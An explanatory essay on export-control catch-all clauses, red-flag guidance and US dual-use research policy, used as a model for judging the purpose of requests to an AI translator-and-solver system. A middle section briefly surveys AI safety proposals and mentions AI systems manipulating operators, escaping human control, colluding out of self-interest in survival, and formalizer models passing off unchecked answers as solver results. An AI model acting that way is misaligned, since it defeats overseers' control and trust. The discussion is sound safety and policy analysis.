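# End-use export controls and dual-use research review as models for judging the purpose of requests to AI solvers

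## Controlling an item and controlling its use

Something is *dual use* if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Export law and research policy both deal with dual-use things, and a problem in applied mathematics shows the difficulty they face. A small aircraft with a fuel engine has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible. The task is to find how much thrust the engine should produce at each moment, given air resistance, the engine's maximum thrust and a limited supply of fuel.

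Write $r$ for position, $v$ for velocity, $u$ for thrust and $m$ for the mass of the aircraft with its remaining fuel. A simplified version of the problem is to choose $u$ so as to make the arrival time $T$ as small as possible, subject to

$$\dot r = v,\qquad m\dot v = u - k|v|v + mg,\qquad \dot m = -c|u|,\qquad |u|\le u_{\max}$$

$$r(0)=a,\qquad r(T)=b,\qquad m(T)\ge m_{\text{empty}}$$

The equation for $m\dot v$ is Newton's law with thrust, drag and gravity, where $k$ sets the strength of the drag. The equation for $\dot m$ describes how the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, at a rate set by $c$. The second line fixes the start $a$ and the destination $b$, and rules out burning more fuel than the tank holds.

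This is a medical-supply problem if $b$ is the car park of a rural clinic and the aircraft carries blood, and a weapons problem if $b$ is a barracks and the aircraft carries explosives. The equations and the best answer are the same in both cases. A condition on the final speed would be a weak clue to the purpose. A drone that lands to make a delivery has to slow down first, and an attack drone does not, but some medical drones drop their parcels by parachute without slowing to land. An attacker who knew about the clue could also ask for a gentle arrival and ignore the last few seconds of the answer.

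### Lists, and where they fail

The simplest way to control dangerous things is *list-based control*, in which a rule applies to the items or organisms named on a published list. An exporter can look up a product before promising it to a buyer, an official can apply the rule without knowing the buyer's plans, and two officials with the same data sheet should reach the same result. Lists also work well where the military version of a product differs measurably from the civilian one, because the list can then specify a range, purity or accuracy above which the rule applies.

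Control lists fail, however carefully they are drafted, when the harmful and harmless versions of an item are identical, because the same item always gets the same verdict. If the drone's motor is on the list, the hospital has to ask for permission along with the arms buyer, and if it isn't, both can buy it freely. Moving a threshold up or down changes how often each mistake happens, but no threshold eliminates both. A rule against solving least-time problems with drag and limited fuel would likewise stop the weapon designer, the blood delivery and a good deal of aeronautics homework.

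The alternative is *purpose-based review*, a judgment triggered by what somebody will or could do with an item. The verdict depends on the item, who wants it, where it is going, and what else they have bought, so two identical motors can get different verdicts. The drawback is that examining the item no longer reveals the deciding facts. Most of them have to come from the people who want it, and those with bad purposes have a strong reason to lie.

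Actual systems combine item controls with use controls. *EAR Part 744*, a set of training slides by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses dual-use exports), describes the ordinary American rule as based on an item's classification and its country of destination. Even this list-based rule therefore includes a crude guess about use, since the country is a proxy for what people there are likely to do. "Catch-all" controls also require a license for items that would not otherwise need one when the user or the use is of concern. The catch-all control on missiles and unmanned aircraft can apply to any item under the US regulations, however ordinary. An unlisted motor would need a license if the exporter knew it was going into an aircraft covered by that control.

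The rules in biology are similarly mixed. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) briefs the US Congress on experiments that give an organism a new or stronger ability. It describes overlapping rules that depend on the organism and the type of experiment. Its central case is a set of studies, public since 2011, of how the H5N1 bird flu virus might pass between mammals through the air. Supporters say such work shows which mutations to watch for and helps vaccine makers prepare. Critics of the same experiments fear an accident, or that a reader will put the published data to another use.

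The flu studies also show that "purpose" is a loose word. The Congressional Research Service points out that an experiment can make a virus more virulent or more transmissible even if nobody intended it. A review that considered only the researcher's aim would miss that danger. Purpose-based review is therefore an umbrella term for questions about what a person means to do and what could come of it.

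### Licenses, regimes and committees

An export license is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. The exporter applies before shipping and states what the item is, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Officials can approve the application, refuse it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on resale. Software and design files can count as exports too. Licensing officers distinguish the *end use*, which is what the recipient will finally do with the item, from the *end user*, the person or body that finally uses it. They need the second term because the buyer named on the order is often a dealer or a freight company, and officials learn little from knowing that the dealer is respectable.

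Refusing an export achieves little if the buyer can order the same item from another country, so supplier states coordinate through the multilateral export control regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear materials and equipment, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, and the Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and a broad range of dual-use goods. Members agree on common lists and guidelines without a treaty, and each government then writes these into its own law and decides its own license applications. Judgments about particular buyers are much harder to share than lists, and they stay with the national authority that made them.

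Research review committees work inside universities, companies and funding agencies. A committee reads the plan for an experiment and asks which organism the researchers will alter, what the altered organism might be able to do, and who could use the results. It can question the researchers and ask for changes, such as a weaker strain, a more secure laboratory or a different publication plan, and it can refer a hard case to the funder. Unlike a licensing officer, who deals with a stranger and a finished product, the committee usually knows the applicant well, perhaps as a colleague, and has to judge a result that does not exist yet.

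### A translator and a solver

The AI arrangement at issue uses two models. The *translator* talks to the human and turns what the human wants into a *formal request*, a statement in mathematics or code. The *solver*, the more powerful model, receives only the formal request and has no information about people or their aims. It returns a solution, which the translator puts back into words. For example, a hospital's logistics manager might type that blood has to reach a clinic as fast as possible. The translator would write the equations above, with the letter $b$ representing the clinic.

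A simpler version of this is already in use. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that turn a written description into variables, an objective and constraints, then pass these to a conventional optimization program. The aim was accuracy, not safety. The experiment compared reasoning in text alone with writing code for an external solver, using problems of growing size in areas such as routing, scheduling and inventory. As the problems grew, text-only reasoning became much less accurate, while leading models with a solver lost little or no accuracy. (A small model did better without the solver on easy problems, because much of the code it wrote failed to run.) The models' main weakness was writing the constraints. This also matters for safety, because the solver cannot restore a constraint that the model leaves out, such as staying clear of houses.

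The way Chen and colleagues built their test problems is even more relevant to judging purpose, though they were not studying that. They started with a set of numbers whose best answer they knew and had a language model write several different business and industrial stories around the problem. A check then confirmed that each version kept the same objective and constraints. One formal problem can therefore fit many stories, and a program can produce them on demand. A solver that receives only the formal problem cannot tell which story it came from.

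The division of labor may be less clean than the description suggests. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (2026) warns that a language model meant only to write the program may work out the answer itself and write that into the program, so that a result no solver has checked looks as trustworthy as one a solver found. In a safety design, the half of the system with knowledge about people would then also be doing some of the solving.

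One reason a designer might want a powerful system that knows nothing about people is ordinary engineering caution. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes *least privilege* among its principles for managing AI agents. Under this principle, a system should have only the access and abilities its job requires, and an equation solver does not need to know what persuades a human. The specific idea of a system without knowledge of people has been around for some time. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) surveyed research on "oracles", a word that covers both modular systems for questions in one domain and a hypothetical superintelligence that only answers questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described "STEM AI", in which developers train a model only on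 abstract science, engineering and mathematics, and use tools that inspect its internal workings to make sure it is not considering anything else. Such a model should be much worse at tricking its operators than one with a detailed picture of human behavior.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give the fullest argument. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network, and human experts check the design. Their approval is better evidence that the design is sound if the system knows about transit but nothing about the experts, because a system that has learned what humans approve of may have fitted the design to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which measures knowledge better when students have studied the subject than when they have studied past papers. They add that a system with accurate models of people is close to being one that manipulates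 them, so an ordinary programming error could have worse results. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, make the related proposal of choosing a narrow AI's field so that it never becomes expert in persuasion or hacking and cannot escape human control by itself.

Proponents of confining models to narrow domains admit that it has drawbacks. Hubinger notes that a model confined to science could still create other models that are not so confined, and that confinement rules out many useful tasks. Bengio and colleagues warn that narrow systems with complementary skills might collude if they are agents with an interest in their own survival.

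Most of this reasoning concerns what an AI system might do to people, and little of it addresses what people might do to each other with the system's help. Kumar and Garrabrant come closest. They imagine a system that has mastered a human-independent task, such as proving theorems or manufacturing with atomic precision, and doubt that giving access to everyone, or to only a few people, would obviously lead to good outcomes. A solver that has no concept of a clinic or a barracks cannot refuse a request because the result is meant for a barracks. It could refuse certain types of problem, but that is list-based control, which fails in the way already described. Kumar and Garrabrant do observe that even abstract tasks carry traces of the human motives behind them. The mass and drag figures in a trajectory problem, for example, might hint at a particular aircraft. But a designer who wants the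 solver to be ignorant of people has a reason to remove these traces, and removing them leaves the solver with less evidence of how its answer will be used.

The translator is therefore the only AI model in the arrangement that can check what a problem is for. It receives the request in the human's own words, can ask where the aircraft is going, and can decline to write the equations. To do this well it needs some knowledge of people, which a design with no human models would rule out. Kumar and Garrabrant, who want researchers to explore such designs alongside those that do model humans, note that humans, or systems that also lack human models, would then have to turn useful tasks into human-independent ones. But a translator with no model of humans could hardly tell a plausible purpose from a false one, so a designer who wants purpose-based review has to allow a model of humans somewhere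 in the system. *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus* sketches a similar gatekeeper that filters by subject rather than purpose, a weaker model that passes on a scientific model's output only when it concerns medical research.

### What to compare

Whether a translator could do the work of a licensing officer or a review committee depends on how well officers and committees do it. The simplest measures are how many cases a system handles and how long applicants wait for a decision. A manufacturer may accept a wait before shipping a machine, and a laboratory can plan around a committee's schedule, but an AI service has a great many users who expect immediate answers.

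The knowledge required is harder to measure and probably matters more. A reviewer has to understand the item well enough to see what it could do, and the applicant well enough to judge whether the stated use is plausible. This knowledge takes time to acquire, so a system can often reduce delays by requiring less of it. The source of the knowledge also matters, because an officer who can consult other agencies or send someone to inspect the recipient's premises is much better placed to judge than one who has only the application form.

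People with harmful purposes can evade a review by lying about the use, buying through a respectable middleman, or going to a supplier who does not ask. Export officials call it *diversion* when an item goes to a use or user other than the one on the application. If the item is a motor, an inspector can at least visit the hospital afterwards and ask to see it. But the solution to a trajectory problem is a file, and its owner can give anyone a copy while the original stays on the hospital's computer.

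## Catch-all end-use and end-user clauses in export law

Catch-all clauses became a normal part of export law in the early 1990s, largely because of Iraq. During the 1980s, Iraqi buyers, often working through front companies, obtained machine tools, electronics and chemical production equipment from Western suppliers, some of which was on no control list. In December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the administration of George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative (EPCI). It would require exporters to get a license even for ordinary goods if they knew the goods were going into a missile, chemical weapons or biological weapons program. After the 1991 war, inspectors in Iraq found a nuclear weapons program much larger than most governments had suspected, built partly with imported dual-use equipment. The European Union included a catch-all clause in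 its first common regulation on dual-use exports in 1994. The US Bureau of Industry and Security still calls the clause on missiles and drones an EPCI control in its *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

### The uses that Part 744 covers

The American clauses are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations apply to most goods, software and technology of US origin, anywhere in the world, and to some foreign products that contain American parts or are made with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Steps for Using the EAR*, calls the classification EAR99 a "basket" for items that fall under the regulations but have no entry on the Commerce Control List. Office chairs and many electric motors are EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 goods to most countries without a license, unless one of the following clauses applies.

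| Use of concern | Items covered | Where the clause applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosives, nuclear facilities without international inspection, some fuel-cycle work | All | Everywhere except 22 exempt countries |
| Missiles and drones | All | Worldwide if they would deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (British and French nuclear forces excepted); in 22 listed countries and territories if their range is at least 300 km or unknown |
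| Chemical and biological weapons | All | Worldwide |
| Military | All items for Russia and Belarus, specified items for the others | Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Military intelligence | All | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria, Venezuela |
| Supercomputers, advanced chips and chip-making equipment | Depends on the use and on what the exporter knows | Mainly China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo |

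Most of these clauses define a use by checkable facts rather than the user's intentions. The nuclear clause in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) applies to a reactor if its owner has no obligation to accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or does not honor that obligation. It applies to the steps closest to a bomb, such as separating isotopes or reprocessing spent fuel, whether or not inspectors have access. Tongele and colleagues add that uranium mining and fusion reactors generally fall outside the clause.

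The missile clause uses range in the same way. *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), treats any drone that can fly 300 km as a use of concern in 22 listed places, whatever the drone carries. The list includes China, Russia and Iran, but also Israel, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. The clause would therefore apply equally to a company building a long-range drone to carry blood between Jordanian hospitals and one building a reconnaissance drone. Officials can consider the medical purpose when they decide on a license, but the exporter still has to apply for one.

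The military clause covers a broader range of uses but, for some countries, fewer items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines military end use to include anything that supports the operation or repair of military equipment, and military end users to include national police forces. For Russia and Belarus, the clause covers every item under the regulations. For China and four other countries, it covers only items on a special supplementary list, which does not include EAR99 goods. An ordinary motor for a Russian army truck therefore needs a license under this clause, but the same motor for a Chinese army truck does not. According to the bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), a law for the 2019 fiscal year authorized controls on American support for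 military intelligence services, and the bureau added a separate clause on them in January 2021. That clause covers all items for China as well.

For advanced computing, the items the clause covers depend on what the exporter knows. Under the February 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, an exporter who knows that a Chinese factory produces advanced chips needs a license to send any item for making chips there. An exporter who knows that the factory makes chips, but not whether they are advanced, needs a license for the listed equipment, materials, software and technology in the electronics category, but can send EAR99 goods without one. The clause also covers chip-design software if the exporter knows it will be used to design an advanced chip for production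 in China.

Part 744 also restricts what people do, even when no American product is involved. Tongele and colleagues explain that US citizens, residents and companies need a license to support any foreign weapons program of the kinds described above, and that support can include consulting or arranging the sale of foreign goods. Published technology and software are mostly outside the regulations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security warns Americans who rely on that exemption to check the rule on support as well. AI solvers provide answers, often built from published mathematics, so the rule on support is a closer precedent than the rules on shipments.

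### Three ways a clause comes to apply

#### The exporter's own knowledge

The first trigger is knowledge, which has a broader meaning in these regulations than in ordinary speech. Knowledge of a circumstance, such as the fact that a buyer makes missiles, includes certainty but also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence", according to the definition reproduced by Export Law Blog. Phrases such as "reason to know" and "reason to believe" have the same meaning. Officials can infer awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts", so a seller who strongly suspects that a buyer makes missiles and deliberately avoids asking has knowledge in the legal sense.

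Lawyers call this avoidance willful blindness. Compliance & Enforcement, a blog hosted by New York University, traces the "high probability" standard in the export rules to 1996 and notes that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, has contained the same definition since 1988. Companies accused of foreign bribery have often paid an agent without asking where the money went, and export cases that involve an intermediary trading company look much the same.

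The definition sets no threshold for a "high probability." The Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) proposed replacing the phrase with "more likely than not" and adding a test of what a reasonable person would have known. Under that wording, an exporter who thought there was a 60% chance that a buyer made missiles would clearly have had knowledge, while under the existing wording a lawyer could argue that 60% is not high. The added test would also have covered exporters who honestly missed what a reasonable person would have noticed. The proposal doesn't seem to have been adopted. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a law firm's note on newer guidance, still gave "high probability" as the standard in 2025.

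The definition also leaves unclear whether a company knows whatever each of its employees knows, as Export Law Blog notes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance is fairly strict. What one employee knows can count against the firm, so the firm needs a procedure for getting worrying information to senior people who can evaluate it. For example, if a salesman hears that the motors are for missiles and tells no one, his knowledge can still count against his employer.

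#### "Is informed" notices

When the government knows more than the exporter, it can send an *"is informed" notice*, which tells a company that it needs a license for a particular transaction, or for particular items going to a particular user. Officials can send a notice if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will be used for, or diverted to, a prohibited purpose. This is a lower bar than the "high probability" standard that applies to exporters. The lower bar is justified because officials may have intelligence that they cannot show to a manufacturer, and because a notice leads to a lost sale rather than a prison term.

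Under the nuclear and missile clauses, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give specific notice. A written version must follow any oral notice within two working days. Goods already in transit must stop until the exporter has a license. An exporter who had knowledge cannot use the lack of a notice as a defense. Officials can give notice only if they hear about a deal in time, which is hard with unlisted goods because most ship without a license application.

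#### The Entity List

The third trigger is a party's inclusion on the Entity List, which identifies companies, people and sometimes addresses that officials have reason to believe are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or are at significant risk of becoming involved. Tongele and colleagues quote the standard as "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts". An interagency committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides on additions and removals. Its other members are the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, with the Treasury joining where appropriate. Each entry specifies which items need a license and how officials will treat applications. The license requirement applies if the listed party has any role in the transaction, including as a middleman. A party can be added for stopping American officials from carrying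 out an end-use check, which is an inspection of whether the recipient and the use are as declared.

In effect, the Entity List turns a judgment about purpose back into list-based control. The committee makes the hard judgment once, with access to intelligence, and every exporter can then apply it by looking up a name. Exporters like this arrangement. Tongele and colleagues report that two July 2024 proposals to widen the controls on military, intelligence and security users drew about 70 public comments. Several asked the agency to limit the new rules on personal support to users named on the Entity List, which would make compliance much easier but remove much of the reason for having a catch-all clause. A parallel Military End-User List had 57 entries, all in China, when Tongele and colleagues described it. They stressed that it was not exhaustive, so an exporter who deals with an unlisted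 Chinese military factory still has to work out what it is.

### Red flags and signed statements

An exporter cannot investigate every customer, so the regulations come with guidance on when to inquire. A *red flag* is any abnormal circumstance suggesting that an export may be headed for an improper use, user or destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters that if they see no red flags, they can rely on what the customer has told them and have no general duty to check it. If they see one, they must inquire. They can go ahead if the inquiry explains the circumstance. Otherwise, they should drop the deal or put the facts before the agency, for example in a license application. If they ship anyway, an enforcement officer may later say they had knowledge.

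The guidance lists 29 examples. Recognizing the older ones takes only common sense about business. In some of them, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers, a buyer offers cash for something expensive that people normally finance, or a customer turns down routine installation and training. An order for 120-volt equipment is odd if it comes from a country that runs on 220. A freight company is a suspicious final destination for machine tools because it wouldn't use them.

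Many of the newer examples are far more technical, and most concern chips and computing. One is a factory that makes ordinary chips but has a bridge or tunnel to a building where somebody makes advanced ones. Another is an order for equipment too sophisticated for the chips that a factory claims to produce. A salesperson could spot the bakery, but it takes an engineer to recognize this mismatch. It is also a red flag if a new customer shares senior engineers with a company on the Entity List, or wants servicing for a machine originally customized for a listed company. (An example concerning customers that listed companies partly own is suspended until November 9, 2026.)

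Under the guidance, exporters must also not "self-blind", which means cutting off information that would normally reach them, for example by telling sales staff to ask customers not to discuss the end use. Such a policy would not protect a company from liability, and officials would usually treat it as making a violation worse. This is an awkward precedent for separating the translator from the solver. The solver is deliberately given no information about people, for reasons unrelated to escaping blame. But an operator who also told the translator not to ask what a calculation was for, or to delete what the user had said about it, would be doing what exporters are forbidden to do.

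Exporters usually answer a red flag by asking the recipient for an *end-user statement*, a signed declaration of who will use the item and for what. License applications contain similar declarations by the applicant and the recipient. In *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats these declarations as part of the regulations. Lying or concealing a material fact in one is a violation.

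Statements matter most when officials have been unable to check. If an inspection fails because nobody can find the company, the company cannot produce the goods or the resale papers, or the foreign government will not cooperate, the agency can put the company on its Unverified List. According to Tongele and colleagues, exporters can then no longer use license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without a license, for shipments involving that company. They must also obtain a statement in which the company confirms the end use, end user and destination and promises to obey the export rules and cooperate with a future check. This statement is weak evidence from a company that could not show an inspector where its last delivery went, but it gives officials a specific claim to test and a clear lie to punish if the claim is false.

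### How officials decide an application

An export that triggers a clause can still be licensed. The exporter applies, and officials follow a review policy that varies from clause to clause. For missiles and drones, they review each case and must deny the license if the export would make a "material contribution" to the spread of the systems covered. They consider factors including the significance of the item, the recipient country's capabilities and objectives, and what assurances that country has given.

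The factors for nuclear exports are the best guide to what a review of purpose involves. Officials ask whether the item is appropriate for the stated use, which is an engineering question, and whether that use is appropriate for the end user, which requires knowing the customer. For example, a vacuum pump may suit a physics laboratory, but the university ordering it may not have a physics department. Officials also consider questions that technical knowledge of the item can't answer: whether the user has previously bought things secretly or diverted shipments, what intelligence there is on the country's nuclear plans, and whether the country's own export controls could stop the item from being passed on.

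Under other clauses, the policy leaves officials little to review. Applications for Russian or Belarusian military use face a policy of denial, except those for food and medicine, which are reviewed case by case. Applications for Chinese military use face a presumption of denial, as do those for military intelligence use under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The advanced-computing clause sets a presumption of denial for companies headquartered in China. It sets a presumption of approval for companies headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries, unless they are majority-owned by a company in China or another embargoed country. In all these cases, the exporter makes most of the judgment about purpose by working out whether the clause applies. The official who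 receives the application mainly decides whether to make an exception.

### Awareness and suspicion in Europe

The EU's clause is Article 4 of its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. It covers unlisted items intended for any of three uses: chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that could deliver them; military use in a country under an arms embargo; or parts for illegally exported military goods. An exporter needs an authorization (the EU term for a license) if the national authority has told it that the items are or may be intended for such a use. An exporter that is itself aware of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorization.

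An American exporter who knows of one of these uses automatically needs a license, while a European exporter must report it to the authority, which decides whether to require an authorization. The American definition of knowledge also covers awareness of a high probability. The EU regulation has no equivalent definition, so "aware" is naturally read as closer to actual knowledge. Member states can close part of this gap, because Article 4 lets them require an authorization under national law when an exporter only has *grounds for suspecting* one of these uses. The same facts can therefore require a license in one EU country and not in another.

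Under Britain's Export Control Order 2008, an exporter with grounds for suspecting that goods are or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction needs a license, unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and is satisfied that the goods will not be used that way. Suspicion of ordinary military use does not have the same effect. The exception for enquiries is sensible because suspicion is a low threshold and exporters need a way to resolve it. The exception also encourages exporters to investigate, whereas a rule based only on awareness can discourage them from asking questions.

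### A servo motor for an unnamed drone maker

Suppose an American manufacturer receives an order for 400 servo motors from a trading company in the United Arab Emirates. Servo motors, which turn to a commanded angle and hold it, move the control surfaces on drones and are also used in robots, camera mounts and packing machines. The trading company writes that the motors are for "a local drone manufacturer" but does not name the manufacturer.

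The manufacturer first checks the motor's specifications against the Commerce Control List, finds no matching entry and classifies the motor as EAR99. If the law controlled only listed items, the manufacturer could ship the motors without waiting for a license.

Next it looks at the parties. The trading company is not on the Entity List or any other list. The drone maker might be, but nobody can check because its name isn't given.

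The manufacturer must next consider how the motors will be used. The Emirates are among the 22 places in the missile clause, and the manufacturer knows from the buyer that the motors will go into drones made there. It does not know whether the drones can fly 300 km, and it has no reason to think they will carry chemical weapons. But the clause also requires a license if the exporter knows that an item will go into *any* drone in one of these places and is "unable to determine" the drone's range or whether it will deliver weapons of mass destruction. The manufacturer can determine neither, so it would break the law by shipping without a license, even if the drones turned out to have a harmless use.

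An exporter who sees no red flags can normally rely on the customer's account without asking more. Under this part of the clause, however, once the exporter knows that it is supplying a drone maker, every unanswered question about the drone counts against shipping. If the trading company had written only "industrial customer", the manufacturer would not have known that drones were involved, and this part of the clause would not have applied. The manufacturer would still have had to ask about the end use if the buyer seemed reluctant to discuss it, because that reluctance is a red flag. Since the more honest message triggers the stricter rule, a dishonest buyer has a reason to be vague.

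The manufacturer writes back asking for the drone maker's name and address, the aircraft's model, range and payload, and a signed end-user statement.

- The drone maker turns out to be a surveying company whose aircraft flies 20 km and carries a camera. Its name is on no list, and its website and brochure agree with the statement. The manufacturer can now determine the range and has no sign of a prohibited use, so it needs no license. On the export filing it enters "No License Required", which is itself a certification, and it keeps the records for five years.
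- The aircraft flies 400 km and delivers medicines. The manufacturer has to apply for a license because of the range. Officials will consider the medicines, the customer and the significance of the motors when they decide whether the export would make a material contribution.
- The answers arrive but do not fit together. At four motors per aircraft, 400 motors are enough for 100 drones, and the company says that it sells ten a year. It may be stocking up, or it may be buying for somebody else. The manufacturer has to resolve this before shipping.
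- The trading company refuses to name its customer. The manufacturer can drop the deal or apply for a license, but an application without an end user gives officials very little to approve.

If an "is informed" notice about the drone maker arrives, the manufacturer needs a license regardless of what is in the brochure and must stop any shipment already on its way.

A European manufacturer with the same order might be free to ship. Being unable to determine a drone's range creates no duty under the EU's triggers, because the exporter is not aware of any prohibited use and the Emirates are not under an EU arms embargo. A British manufacturer would have to decide whether an anonymous drone maker gave it grounds to suspect a weapon of mass destruction, and most would probably say no. The American rule covers this order because somebody had already written a clause, itself a kind of list, about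 drones of unknown capability in particular places.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased list-based controls on certain finished civil drones in January 2026 and again in August. According to *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026), a note by the trade law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, the August rule raised one national security threshold from 30 minutes of flight endurance to three hours but kept the controls on military end uses and end users. As more drones fall below the list's thresholds, the catch-all clauses become the main check on where they go.

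### Chips for training AI models

On May 13, 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the same clauses to a much less tangible use, the training of AI models. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) stated that access to advanced chips for this training could enable weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. It described three activities that may need a license under Part 744.

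One activity is exporting advanced chips to a cloud provider in any country, if the exporter knows that the provider will use them to train models for a company headquartered in those countries. Another is a "transfer (in-country)", which includes a change of end use or end user even if no chip crosses a border. A data center in Malaysia that starts training models for a Chinese client could therefore need an American license for chips it bought legally a year earlier. The last is an American's support for such training, for example under a service contract.

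The exporter can observe less at each step between the sale and the final use. The chip maker sells to a cloud provider, the provider rents computing time to a client, the client trains a model, and somebody eventually uses the model for a weapon or for spying. Even the client may not know the final use when training begins. The statement is not quite consistent about how much of this chain an exporter has to know. Its general sentence requires knowledge that the *model* will serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose, but its descriptions of the three activities mention only knowledge that the training is for a company from one of the countries of concern. A cautious exporter will treat the location of the client's headquarters as enough, so in practice it will check the client's nationality instead of the model's purpose.

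The statement is guidance and has no regulatory text of its own, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argued that it and its companion documents "confer 'knowledge' on the exporter community". A chip seller that has read the statement can hardly claim to be unaware of the danger. WilmerHale's wording may be slightly too strong, because the agency wrote that access to chips "has the potential to enable" these uses, which is well short of the high probability in the legal definition. Still, the statement certainly makes it harder to ignore other evidence about a particular client. The agency also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such training even if they had broken no rule.

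The statement still appears to be in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year, which covers events as late as March 2026, lists it as guidance, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Bureau of Industry and Security Policy Statement on Controls*, gives its status as "adopted". On the day of the statement, the Commerce Department also announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a broad set of licensing rules for chips and AI models issued in the last days of the Biden administration. In January 2026, the red-flag guidance still contained a trace of the older approach. It advises American cloud providers to be wary when a foreign company wants help training certain powerful models, because the client can send the finished model anywhere as a file.

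## Institutional review of dual-use research

Export law kept its lists and added catch-all clauses. American policy on dual-use research in the life sciences also began with a list, but the latest version, dated July 20, 2026, has no list of organisms. A project involving almost any organism that can harm people, animals, plants or property can now come under review, depending on what the experiment might do to the organism.

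### Five policies in fourteen years

The White House issued the first policy in March 2012, a few months after the dispute over the H5N1 flu papers began. It required federal agencies to look for *dual-use research of concern* (DURC) among the projects they were funding. A second policy, in 2014, required universities and companies that received federal money to find such projects themselves. Both policies applied to 15 named agents and toxins and to seven kinds of experiment, such as those that make an agent more transmissible or harder to treat. If a project involved at least one of each, reviewers then had to judge whether it met the definition of DURC.

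That definition has changed little since. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) defines DURC as life-science research that can be reasonably anticipated to provide knowledge, products or technologies that somebody could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The modification clause matters because nearly all of microbiology could eventually help a determined attacker. A textbook is dual use, but an attacker would still have a lot of work to do after reading it.

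The two lists made the 2012 and 2014 policies easy to apply. Most biologists could see within a minute that their organism was not among the 15. But the policies did not require review of dangerous experiments on unlisted organisms.

In October 2014, after the H5N1 debate and unrelated safety lapses in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments on influenza, MERS and SARS viruses. The Congressional Research Service reports that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects the institute thought the pause covered. A framework published in January 2017 offered a way to end the pause. It covered research likely to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential, whatever the species. It called for each funding department to set up its own review, but only the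 Department of Health and Human Services did.

People still disagreed about what the rules covered after the list of species was dropped. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the main US funder of medical research), had modified a bat coronavirus and found that the result could infect human cells. Some critics said that the 2014 pause should have stopped this work and that the 2017 framework should have covered it. Others replied that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the change had not enhanced its transmissibility. The NIH reportedly concluded that the study met neither set of criteria. Applying a rule about enhancement requires comparing the modified virus with the original, and the two sides disagreed about what new abilities the modification had added.

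The 2024 policy merged the two tracks. Category 1 was the old DURC system with a much longer list of agents and nine experimental outcomes instead of seven. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Projects in either category could still go ahead, but the funding agency had to decide whether the potential benefits justified the potential risks. For Category 2, a panel from the agency's parent department also had to find that no less risky method could answer the same question equally well, and that the work was ethically justifiable.

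| Policy | What brought a project under review | What reviewers decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 agents and toxins, with one of seven kinds of experiment | Whether the project was DURC and how to reduce the risk |
| 2017 | Likely creation, transfer or use of an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential | Whether the department should fund it |
| 2024 | A longer list of agents with one of nine outcomes, or an enhanced pandemic pathogen of any species | Whether the benefits justified the risks |
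| 2026 | Any biological agent, with one of seven outcomes and possible serious consequences for society | Whether the project falls under a funding ban |

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), universities had already prepared to implement the 2024 rules. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and for a suspension of such research in the United States at least until the new policy was ready.

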